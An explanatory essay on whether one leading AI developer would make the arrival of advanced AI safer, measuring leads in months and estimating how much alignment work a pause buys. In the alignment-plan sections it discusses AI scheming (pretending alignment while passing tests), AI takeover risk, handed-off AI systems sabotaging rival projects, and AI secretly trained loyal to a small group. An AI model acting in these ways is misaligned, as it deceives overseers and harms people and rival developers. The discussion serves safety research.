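# Would a single leading AI developer make the transition to advanced AI safer? How to judge the argument

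## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

The single-leader argument in AI governance holds that the arrival of very powerful AI will go better if one company, state or joint project is clearly ahead of all the others. Supporters reason that a developer with a comfortable lead can stop and fix a system that behaves in ways its makers do not understand. If a rival were just behind, the developer could not stop without being overtaken, and the rival might take less care. Critics answer that an organisation its competitors cannot catch may also be too powerful for voters and courts to control.

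Governments have begun to take sides. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which examines how the US government might run such a project, warns that a careless one could damage national security more than leaving development to private firms, as now.

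The argument combines four claims: a leader can use its lead to do safety work, racing pressure disappears, one actor can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and one actor coordinates more easily than many. Each claim has its own premises, and a given lead can satisfy one claim's premises but fall far short of another's.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best human experts in nearly every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to reaching superintelligence. It is called fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts years.

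Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the control problem and distinguishes it from the political problem of ensuring that the people who command such systems use them for the common good. A long lead for one developer could make the control problem easier to solve but the political problem worse.

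Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run AI, which depends on chips, electricity and time. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back afterwards.

The safety tax is the extra time or compute a developer uses, or the performance it gives up, to make a system safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states as fact that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. But Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 28* (2015), argued that the tax may not always be positive, because customers may reward careful firms, and safety and capability may support each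 other in AI that works closely with people.

### Three strengths of "single leader"

A developer is months ahead if its nearest rival would need months to match its current systems. A developer with that lead can choose its own pace for a while, but it cannot make anyone else slow down.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a dominant developer's position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that people who favour racing tend to use milder words. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority".

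According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a lead of months becomes dominance only if, once AI is improving AI, capability doubles in much less time than the gap to the nearest rival. If the gap is L, the doubling time is d, and both sides grow at the same steady rate, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2 to the power L/d. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader twice as capable as its rival if the doubling time is six months, and 64 times as capable if it is one month. The essay leans towards the slower case because training a successor model took three to six months at the time of writing, which allows one or two rounds of improvement in half a year.

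Even a leader ahead by a large factor has to turn that advantage into power in the world before the rival catches up. According to the essay, cyberattack is the fastest route, and a leader probably could not gather enough political influence or buy enough compute within months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached a similar view in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He thought very fast change could make a lead decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner of a race would completely dominate the losers.

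A singleton is a stronger condition still, and it describes a world order rather than a competitor. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as an order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. A singleton can also form without a leader, for example through a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. A dominant developer that declines to use its advantage has not created a singleton.

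### Where the argument comes from

The oldest strand of the argument comes from Bostrom's 2005 note, published in a philosophy journal the following year. He wrote that any singleton, good or bad, can solve global coordination problems, and he listed arms races first. He added that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could become a singleton by stopping others from catching up. But he was not arguing for letting somebody win, since one outcome he wanted a singleton to prevent was a single state or group using a decisive technological advantage to harm everyone else. He thought a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

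*Superintelligence* added the race dynamic. If several projects are close and the first gains most of the reward, each may give up safety for a better chance of winning. According to Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom's remedy was collaboration, ideally begun early, while nobody yet knows who stands to gain most. He first spelled out the possible benefits of a lead itself in the 2017 paper.

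OpenAI's charter offered another way to arrive at a single leader, in which the runner-up withdraws. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified. *Our principles* (2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not repeat the promise. Altman prefers power spread widely among people to power held by a few companies, though he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI efforts on safety before going further.

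The best-known version today comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In his version, the leader is a US-led alliance of democracies and the rival is China. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let the leader "cash in" part of its advantage, for instance by delaying six months in the middle of a fast takeoff or by moving a large share of its compute to alignment. Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty would be unstable because either side could gain so much by breaking out of it. In his account, a deal comes later, once China can see that it will lose. China would then accept safety norms and limits on the spread of weapons in return for non-interference and a share of the benefits.

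David Matolcsi extends the strong form of the argument in *Pause at least after unipolarity* (2026). He expects some country, coalition or AI to eventually hold something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. He finds this prospect alarming and would rather pause AI development sooner, but he argues that once such a monopoly exists, the excuse for racing weakens and development should stop for a long time.

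### Claim 1: a leader can spend its lead on alignment

Some safety work may only become possible late in development. Bostrom argued in 2017 that if part of the control mechanism depends on the details of the finished system, the developer has to stop making the system smarter until that part is ready. He gave the example of a six-month pause to design, install and test it. In a tight race, a less careful team may overtake one that pauses that long. A lead also allows a developer to accept worse performance for the sake of safety. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which the developer could accept for a time if no competitor were close.

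Being ahead by months can be enough here, provided that:

- the lead is real, and the leader knows roughly how long it is;
- rivals cannot wipe it out by stealing or copying the leader's work during the pause;
- more time or compute at that stage produces real progress on alignment;
- the missing work fits inside the lead;
- the leader spends the lead this way, and not on new products or on getting further ahead.

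### Claim 2: racing pressure disappears

Racing pressure is the incentive to move faster, or to cut safety work, because a rival might get there first. Without rivals, the incentive should disappear. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats this as a matter of degree, so the US has less reason to race as its lead over China grows. Forethought accepts the odd consequence that speeding up now could reduce racing later, because it lengthens the lead.

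For the pressure to disappear, and for safety to gain from its disappearance, four things have to be true:

- The pressure comes mainly from rivals, rather than from investors, customers or the developer's own ambition.
- The leader believes that its rivals are far behind. A perceived challenger, meaning a rival that the leader thinks may be close, can press as hard as a real one.
- The rivals do not respond by speeding up. Forethought warns that merging the western projects might prompt China to do the same.
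- Competition was not doing much good. Rival firms scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

### Claim 3: nonproliferation becomes enforceable

Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI capabilities, or the means of building them, out of other hands. The argument for it depends on some technologies favouring attack over defence. Bostrom imagines that engineering a microorganism to devastate the natural environment becomes cheap, while protection stays prohibitively expensive. If many independent actors have the technology, one of them eventually releases the organism, perhaps by accident or in a blackmail attempt. Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear regime, in which countries get help with peaceful uses of the technology in exchange for restraint, and American military power backs the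 bargain.

The premises are heavier than those for spending a lead on alignment:

- Some AI capabilities favour attack so strongly that their spread is itself the danger.
- Building them requires something that a leader can guard or withhold, such as advanced chips, model weights or unpublished methods.
- The leader's own security is good enough that it does not become the source of the leak.
- The leader can detect a developer that refuses to comply, and stop it. This takes dominance.
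- Enforcement does not start a war. Matolcsi thinks it too optimistic to assume that all nine nuclear powers would go along with such an order peacefully.

Alignment work also uses up some of the lead, which leaves the developer less time for enforcement. Bostrom suggests doing both at once, with the front-runner getting by on a slower, safer AI while it arranges enough global coordination to keep others from launching faster and more dangerous ones. This would be hard to do with a short lead.

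### Claim 4: one actor coordinates more easily than many

Bostrom argued that having more competitors near the front makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is then 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten. Real developers watch and imitate each other, so their choices are not independent, but the risk still rises with the number of developers.

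The advantage of small numbers depends on further premises:

- The leader behaves as a unitary actor, with one set of goals and one decision-maker. Teams inside a merged project can race each other, as Forethought points out.
- The leader is at least as careful as a typical developer in the group it replaces. In the arithmetic above, a single developer with a 70 percent chance of recklessness is worse than ten ordinary ones.
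- The main obstacle to safety is failure to agree, rather than ignorance. A lone developer that misjudges its AI makes the mistake on everyone's behalf.
- Getting down to one actor does not cost more safety than it gains. Bostrom warned in 2005 that trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with significant power, carries costs and risks of its own.

### The main worry: concentrated power

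Critics can accept all of this and still ask who would restrain the leader. Bostrom noted that when an ordinary state ruins itself, others overtake it, some of its people emigrate and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. Under a bad singleton none of these protections would work, because "all the eggs are in one basket." The same problem can arise well short of world government. Forethought argues that with a single western project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose malpractice, or to discover that somebody had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to a small group. It also expects that the rest of the world would have poorer access to advanced AI and that the project would grow closer to the US government. Formal checks could help, but the project could abandon them more easily than it could ignore a competitor. For these reasons Forethought tentatively judges centralisation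 harmful on balance, though it calls the question very unclear. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which favours a world of several powerful AIs, adds that the mere prospect of a takeover might provoke rivals to strike first. Supporters of a single leader have a serious reply. Aschenbrenner argues that if the cautious democracies hold back, a dictatorship may get superintelligence instead and use it to make its rule permanent.

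### A developer six months ahead

A hypothetical company appears to be six months ahead of its three competitors. Two of them are in the same country, under the same government and laws, and the third is abroad, where that government cannot command it. Six months is an outside estimate of how long the nearest competitor would need to match the company's best present system. The company is ahead, but it could become dominant only if capability were doubling much faster than every six months, and it is far from being a singleton.

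The delays in Bostrom's 2017 example and Aschenbrenner's are both six months, so either would use up the company's entire lead. The company cannot safely use all six months, because it has to subtract the time rivals gain by theft and copying, and a reserve in case the estimate is wrong. If rivals gain two months and the company keeps one in reserve, its usable lead is three months, half of what Bostrom's safety work would take.

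The three competitors also pose different problems. The government could bind the two domestic ones by law or merge them with the leader. But the foreign one would remain, with a new reason to hurry and a single target for its spies.

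## Measuring how far ahead the leader is

Nobody can observe the length of a lead until the nearest rival has caught up. Analysts estimate it mostly from the test scores of released models, and the choices they make can change the estimate by months.

### From scores to months

The most convenient measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, on a scale fixed by setting two older models at 130 and 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, a gap of G points equals 12G/14 months, or roughly a month for every 1.2 points. In a fast takeoff, scores would rise faster, so each point would represent less time.

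In November 2026 this conversion went wrong within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It scored 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The conversion turns those five points into a lead of 4.3 months. Eight days later, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A small gap may have remained, since Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its separate index.

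The formula gives the time that the frontier as a whole usually takes to gain five points. OpenAI needed far less because it was about to release a better model, so much of Anthropic's apparent 4.3-month lead was a difference in release dates. Comparing released models can also understate a lead, since a company may hold back its most capable system for safety or commercial reasons. An outsider who sees only released models cannot tell which of these errors is larger.

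The scores are uncertain. Epoch's trend put the frontier at 168 in mid-November, with a 90 percent chance that the next leading model would score between about 164.5 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range, which might mean that progress was speeding up or might be luck. Epoch now also publishes the odds that one model is more capable than another, which are 99 percent for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1 but only 72 percent for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5.

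The length of a lead is also different from the time a developer spends in first place. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top of the index for 352 days from March 2023, and that no later model has lasted more than 98. The median time at the top is about seven weeks. Some changes in first place reflect tiny differences in score, and a company's new model can also replace its own earlier one. OpenAI's models held first place for six months, from December 2025 to June 2026, but in February 2026 its best model was only 1.2 points ahead of Anthropic's, a lead of about one month.

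A model that scores high on the index may not be good at the work that matters for a lead. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If the index doesn't measure part of what research requires, a developer could be ahead on the index but no better than its rivals at building its next model.

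### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

To compare countries, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day, finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, and counts the time between the two. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. Epoch found that the gap has averaged 7 months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14. At the time of that analysis, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

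The method gives quite different answers on neighbouring days. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Epoch's scores for that summer give these gaps:

| Day in 2026 | Best Chinese model and score | When US models passed that level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 11 December 2025 | 7.1 months |
| 16 July | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
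| 13 August | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5 March 2026 | 5.3 months |

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the lead of six to twelve months on which US policymakers had relied might have collapsed. The lead did shrink by nearly three months overnight. But it then grew by a day every day, as it does until the follower's next release, and within four weeks it had recovered a third of the drop. An average over several releases is a better guide than the lead measured on launch day.

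The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12. On Epoch's broader index, Kimi K3 was slightly behind Opus 4.8 and five points behind Fable 5.

A small revision to a model's score can change the estimated gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch's backward-looking method puts the same model 5.2 months behind using the scores Epoch published in early summer, and 6.5 months behind using its September scores. DeepSeek's score changed by only half a point between the two versions, but that was enough to move it out of the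 one-point band around an older American model.

The estimated lag of open-weight models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average, if an open model counts as having caught up once the older leading model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in scores over the same period was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. Epoch thinks the real gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot prepare for, and because the leading companies do not release everything they have.

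Later estimates fall in the same range. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware covered a Mozilla report in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Dan Wang's *America and China*, published in November in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may be as long as nine months.

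China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) instead reports a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Kimi K3's score in July was also about 3 percent below Claude Fable 5's, a difference equivalent to more than four months. On a scale with an arbitrary zero, a percentage gap doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is in time.

The estimates put the best Chinese models about four to nine months behind the best released American ones. The range comes mostly from differences in definitions and dates, and much less from disagreement about the models.

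### Compute and research speed

A lead measured in months shows how far apart two developers are today. Whether the gap grows depends on their research speeds, which may increasingly depend on compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, Forethought) argues on these grounds that America's real advantage over China is its multiyear lead in compute, and that its few months' lead in research matters less. The paper concludes that the US could probably afford pacing, which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed.

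He puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one, and Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, also a ratio of roughly seven to one. The argument does not depend on which estimate is right.

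Once AI systems do much of the research, a laboratory with more chips can make faster progress because it can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. In a July 2026 letter described by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies said their firms were close to fully automating AI research.

Extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally, because only some of the work can be done in parallel. Some experiments cannot start until earlier ones have finished, a large training run takes time however many others run beside it, and a thousand AI researchers will repeat some of one another's work. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. That is close to the square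 root of 3.5, which is 1.87. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a laboratory needs four times the compute to double its speed.

By the same rule, the laboratory could match its rival's research speed with 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If it used twice the rival's research compute, it would work 1.4 times as fast and gain about five months on the rival in a year. If it used all its compute for research, it would work 1.9 times as fast and gain 0.9 months every month, so it could win back four months spent on safety in about four and a half months. The leader can therefore rebuild its lead after using it up, for as long as its compute advantage lasts.

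If American laboratories had been working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones all along, the gap would have widened by almost eleven months a year, but it has mostly stayed between four and nine months. Compute may have begun to matter this much only recently, now that AI does more of the research. Chinese laboratories may also use their chips better, or copy enough American work to cancel the difference. If copying is the reason, more compute alone will not protect the lead.

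Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail, one of which is that China might pool its compute when the US cannot. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that this matters because a country needs enough chips in one laboratory to match a leading training run, whatever the national total. It judged that China had enough to match American runs of about 100,000 chips, though it expected a single run to need millions by 2030. If four American companies shared the US total equally, each would have 2.25 times China's entire supply, and its advantage in research speed over a fully pooled Chinese project would drop from 1.9 to 1.5. Parrack's figures offer a partial answer, because if China put half of its compute into research, each leading American company could match that with a small part of its own, about a fifth in this illustration.

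Export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, might also fail while the US was going slowly. Parrack describes the compute lead as multiyear, which suggests that it would not vanish at once, but it could shrink faster than "multiyear" implies. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI compute added worldwide each year is growing about 2.5-fold annually. At that rate, some 60 percent of all capacity is less than a year old, so a change in who receives new chips would soon alter the ratio.

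Finally, the US might misjudge its pace and let China pull ahead. To guard against this, Parrack suggests tying US research spending to China's, for instance at double, though this requires a good estimate of what China spends. He adds that even if the two countries' AI systems were equally capable, the US could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough for several defenders against every AI attacker. That would be a military and economic advantage, but unlike a lead in capability, it would not give the US time to stop and repair a faulty system.

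### What shortens a lead

Parrack himself calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy much of it overnight. The quickest way is to steal a model's weights, which gives the thief the leader's present system. The leader then loses its lead in present capability, though it may still be better at building the next model. Parrack, citing the research organisation RAND, writes that frontier laboratories are not on track to withstand attacks by a state and would probably need help. IFP sees a market failure, because a company that spends enough on security to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind its competitors.

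A follower can use distillation to learn from a rival's model without breaking in. It sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets it learn from what the leader spent heavily to develop, but only from models it can access. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for China's progress. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, among the reasons why Chinese laboratories may now fall further behind. Because both are acting at once, nobody can say by how many months distillation had narrowed the gap. Anthropic also blames distillation and gaps in the export controls for keeping Chinese laboratories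 close, but it sells the models in question and would benefit from tighter rules.

Methods spread in more ordinary ways. Epoch AI describes researchers gossiping, changing employers and working out a rival's innovation from public information. Sometimes learning that something can be done is enough to make other laboratories put serious effort into doing it themselves. Published papers and open weights reveal even more, and falling training costs make it cheaper to match a level that another developer has already reached.

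A leader can also lose time through problems of its own. Parrack notes that by the autumn of 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks to months.

Copying does help the leader in one way, because followers that depend partly on its progress slow down when it does. *America First*, an essay on open models, calls it very plausible that slowing American development would also slow open models elsewhere. If the leader paused, its lead would then shrink by less than the length of the pause. But followers would slow down only after they had absorbed the leader's existing models and methods.

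### From six months to four

The hypothetical company with a six-month lead has a nominal advantage of about seven ECI points. Earlier, it had three usable months after deducting two for theft and copying and one as a reserve. If it keeps its best model from the public, rivals cannot distil it. Deducting one month for leaked methods and hiring and one as a reserve then leaves four usable months. These deductions are assumptions, since no study has measured how many months a particular company loses in these ways.

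The reserve is small. One month corresponds to about 1.2 points on the index, while Epoch's 90 percent range for a leading model typically extends around three points in each direction. The reserve also wouldn't cover a surprise like OpenAI's in November, when a gap that looked like four months closed in eight days. Such a surprise is more likely to come from the two domestic competitors, because they can buy the same chips as the leader and hire the same researchers. The foreign competitor may have far less compute, but the four-month lead would disappear if its government stole the weights and had the chips to run them.

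## Estimating how much alignment work a lead buys

The hypothetical company from the previous sections has four usable months. To estimate how much its work in that time would reduce the danger, it first has to decide when to stop making its AI more capable, what to do during the pause, and how much of the lead to save for afterwards.

### How much time different plans allow

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sorts the possibilities by how much political will they need. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes four plans and a fifth case in which hardly anyone tries:

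| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A willing leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Whatever a limited share of compute allows |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

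By his own judgement, the risk of an AI takeover is 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Plan B relies on a single leading state and Plan C on a single leading company. The hypothetical company is in the lower half of Plan C's range.

A few months is far too short to work out how to align superintelligence, so Plan C has a smaller aim. The company tries to make one generation of AI trustworthy enough to take over the rest of the job, then hands off to it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, argues that this first generation does not have to be perfectly aligned, only aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better on all three counts. An AI that meets this standard is in what the essay calls the "Basin of Good Deference". Greenblatt is fairly confident that something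 like this basin exists but does not know how hard it is to reach. If it does not exist, a lead of a few months would help much less, because humans would have to keep doing the alignment work themselves.

### The company plan in AI 2040

The most detailed version of Plan C is the alignment roadmap that accompanies AI 2040, a 2026 plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. AI 2040 favours a long coordinated slowdown, but the roadmap, which Greenblatt co-wrote, covers the case where no slowdown happens. It assumes that a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months, and that its managers will accept several months of delay but lean towards going ahead. It is presented as a very rough draft.

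In the first phase, preparation, AI is still too weak to threaten humanity directly or to speed up safety research very much. The phase ends roughly when AI triples the speed of the human work in AI research. If the employees who signed the July 2026 letter about automated research were right, companies are near that point or already past it.

In the second phase, the company keeps scaling but uses its AI for safety work. The AI helps to build tests, and to create and study models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Researchers also try to make it better at the conceptual work that alignment depends on, where answers are hard to check. The company also uses some of the AI labour to gain time, for example by designing technology that lets countries verify each other's promises.

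The pause is the third phase. It starts when the AI reaches the minimum capability for a handoff, meaning that it could run AI development and safety research if it were also aligned. The company then stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead on closing the gap between "capable enough" and "trustworthy enough". The work has a natural order:

1. Rule out scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while it pursues other goals. A schemer would behave well in any test it recognised, so test results mean little until researchers have dealt with this.
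2. Build tests of how the AI behaves on the tasks it will have after the handoff, including open-ended research that humans cannot check.
3. Improve the AI against some of those tests and hold others back, to find out whether it has learned to do the work or only to pass.

The fourth phase begins with the handoff, after which the AI systems manage further development and inherit the rivalry with other developers. The roadmap lists four ways they could keep a rival from building a misaligned superintelligence. They could share an alignment method with competitors, advance faster than everyone else, get governments to impose rules, or sabotage competing projects. Sharing a method is the least alarming option, but it works only if the safety tax is low, because a competitor in a hurry will not adopt a method that slows it down.

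The paper argues for a deliberate handoff at a chosen moment. But it predicts that companies will probably scale past the threshold too quickly while insisting that humans are still in charge, until the humans can no longer follow what is going on. Even for a company that follows the plan, the paper says takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

### Why the roadmap pauses late

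The main reason to delay a pause until AI is more capable is that better AI does safety research faster, so each month of the pause produces more of it. Researchers can also study systems closer to the ones they are worried about. This argument holds only if the danger before the pause is small compared with the danger after it. If the company could lose control of its AI before pausing, waiting would not be worth the risk.

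Redwood Research argues against waiting even longer, until the AI is well beyond the minimum level, though the same reasoning seems to favour it. More capable AI is more likely to scheme and harder to oversee, and AI at the minimum level would already be very fast, perhaps more than 30 times human speed. If humans need a few months to understand and verify the work, it hardly matters whether the AI works at 20 or 500 times human speed. An AI that has taken over the work can also decide for itself whether to hand off to something smarter, after much more thought than humans would have time for.

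The roadmap allows for exceptions in both directions. A company should stop earlier if:

- it could not keep a more capable system contained;
- its lead is long enough to pay for an early pause as well as a late one;
- its security is so poor that rivals advance mainly by taking its work, in which case going slowly costs little.

It might go further before stopping if:

- the AI's ability, rather than human understanding, is what holds safety research back;
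- it has a method that it trusts to prevent scheming at higher levels;
- it plans something other than a handoff, such as using AI to emulate human brains in software;
- its managers refuse to stop at all, so that a safety team can only make the best of each new model.

The security exception matters for the hypothetical company because its foreign competitor may depend heavily on stolen or copied work. But its two domestic competitors probably do not, and they would keep advancing during an early slowdown.

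### A plan that leaves the stopping point open

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, wrote a plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, whose only aim is to prevent a takeover by AI or by a small group of humans. Until AI makes software research about three times as fast, Magma scales almost as quickly as it can and rejects safety measures that would slow it by more than about 5 percent. It uses most of its safety budget to prepare for later by warning the public, building extreme security, and learning how to get good safety research out of AI.

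Up to this point, the plan and its goal are similar to the roadmap's. Magma needs an automated researcher at least as trustworthy and capable as the people it replaces, but does not have to make superhuman AI safe. But Clymer gives no default stopping point after the threefold speed-up. Magma then steers towards one of three outcomes: it replaces its human researchers with AI, joins a long coordinated pause, or gives up its place in the race. Clymer prefers the coordinated pause, if Magma can get it.

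In the third option, Magma slows down alone, lets others overtake it, and puts its remaining money into research and advocacy. The roadmap includes the same option. It says it is doubtful that any chief executive would agree, and warns that competitors might not use the alignment methods the company passed on. It adds that, in hindsight, this might look like the obviously right thing to have done. The option is awkward for the single-leader argument because it implies that a responsible company might do better to give up its lead.

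The agreement between the two plans is weak evidence that either is right. Both plans come from a small group of researchers who borrow from each other (Clymer credits Greenblatt with the term "self-immolation" for the third option), and no company has tried either one.

### What AI labour can and cannot speed up

By Clymer's hopeful calculation, a company would get more than six years of progress if AI made its safety research ten times as fast for eight months. At that rate, the hypothetical company's lead would amount to several years of progress, and the difference between three months and four would hardly matter.

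The roadmap's own estimates are lower. It predicts that safety research will go about three times as fast on average between the threefold speed-up of AI research labour and the arrival of a superhuman programmer, which it associates with a fifteenfold speed-up. One version of the estimate raises the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6, so a threefold speed-up becomes 1.9 for safety and a fifteenfold one becomes 5. At the pause itself, one author gives an 80 percent range of 5 to 100 for AI research, which the same rule converts to roughly 2.6 to 16 for safety. Three months of pause would therefore produce between 8 months and 4 years of safety research at the old pace. The top of this range is probably too high, because the roadmap predicts that safety will lag somewhat further behind when the speed-up is large.

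Safety work lags because so much of it is hard to check. Developers train AI on tasks with clear right answers, such as code that runs, and the AI improves fastest there. It is weaker where a plausible argument and a sound one look alike. Writing the software for an experiment, running hundreds of variations and searching for flaws in a security system are all things that large numbers of AI workers can do in parallel. Other parts of the job are slower:

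- **Human judgement.** Somebody has to decide whether a test resembles the real task, whether an AI's argument for its own successor's safety is sound, and whether the evidence justifies a handoff. The company cannot leave these decisions to the AI whose trustworthiness is in question.
- **Long experiments.** Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked for a very long time, or when huge numbers of copies influence one another. Redwood Research wants AI that stays aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work. Fast AI can shorten such a trial, but it still has to run.
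- **Compute.** Safety experiments compete for chips with customers and capability research. A pause frees the chips that capability research was using. Compute may also be less of a limit here than in capability research, since the roadmap's authors think safety research probably gains relatively more from labour, compared with compute, than capability research does.

Even a small amount of work that AI cannot speed up can determine whether a project fits within the lead. Suppose a safety project would take a human team twelve months, and AI cannot shorten 2.4 of them. If AI does everything else k times as fast, the project takes 2.4 + 9.6/k months. That comes to 3.4 months at ten times the speed and 2.5 months at a hundred times. To finish in three months, the company needs AI to do everything else 16 times as fast, which is the top of the range above. If AI could not shorten 3.6 of the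 twelve months, no amount of AI labour would get the project done in three.

A company can do much of the slow work before the pause, while it is still scaling. It can build and debate its tests, agree on what evidence would justify a handoff, and train the people who will judge that evidence. Clymer worries that very few people have thought hard about how to evaluate safety research, so a company that suddenly had powerful AI help would waste a lot of it. Two companies with the same lead could get very different amounts of safety from it, and preparation may matter more than an extra month or two.

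### The reserve after the handoff

The hypothetical company has set aside one month in case its estimate of the lead is wrong. It also needs to set aside time for the AI systems that take over its alignment work, because they will have to keep their successors aligned while the competition continues.

Redwood Research suggests a lead of about a month. Greenblatt guesses that if the handoff to AI systems starts well, a lead of that size gives them a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks, though he puts a question mark after the number. How much time they need depends on how much extra effort it takes to keep each new generation trustworthy, which might be negligible or might be ten times the work of making the systems more capable. The AI systems could also gain time by making deals with rivals or sharing safety methods.

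The guess applies only if the handoff starts well. A larger reserve would not rescue a company that had handed off to a scheming AI, so when the evidence about scheming is poor, the company would do better to lengthen the pause. The roadmap likewise recommends a longer pause if the AI seems to be scheming or the preparations are going badly, and a shorter one if competitors are getting close.

### Turning months into risk

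The plans describe what to do with a lead but don't give a way to calculate how much safer a given number of months makes the world. The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a model for calculating this. Gan uses it mainly to study competing laboratories, but its account of safety research also applies to a single one.

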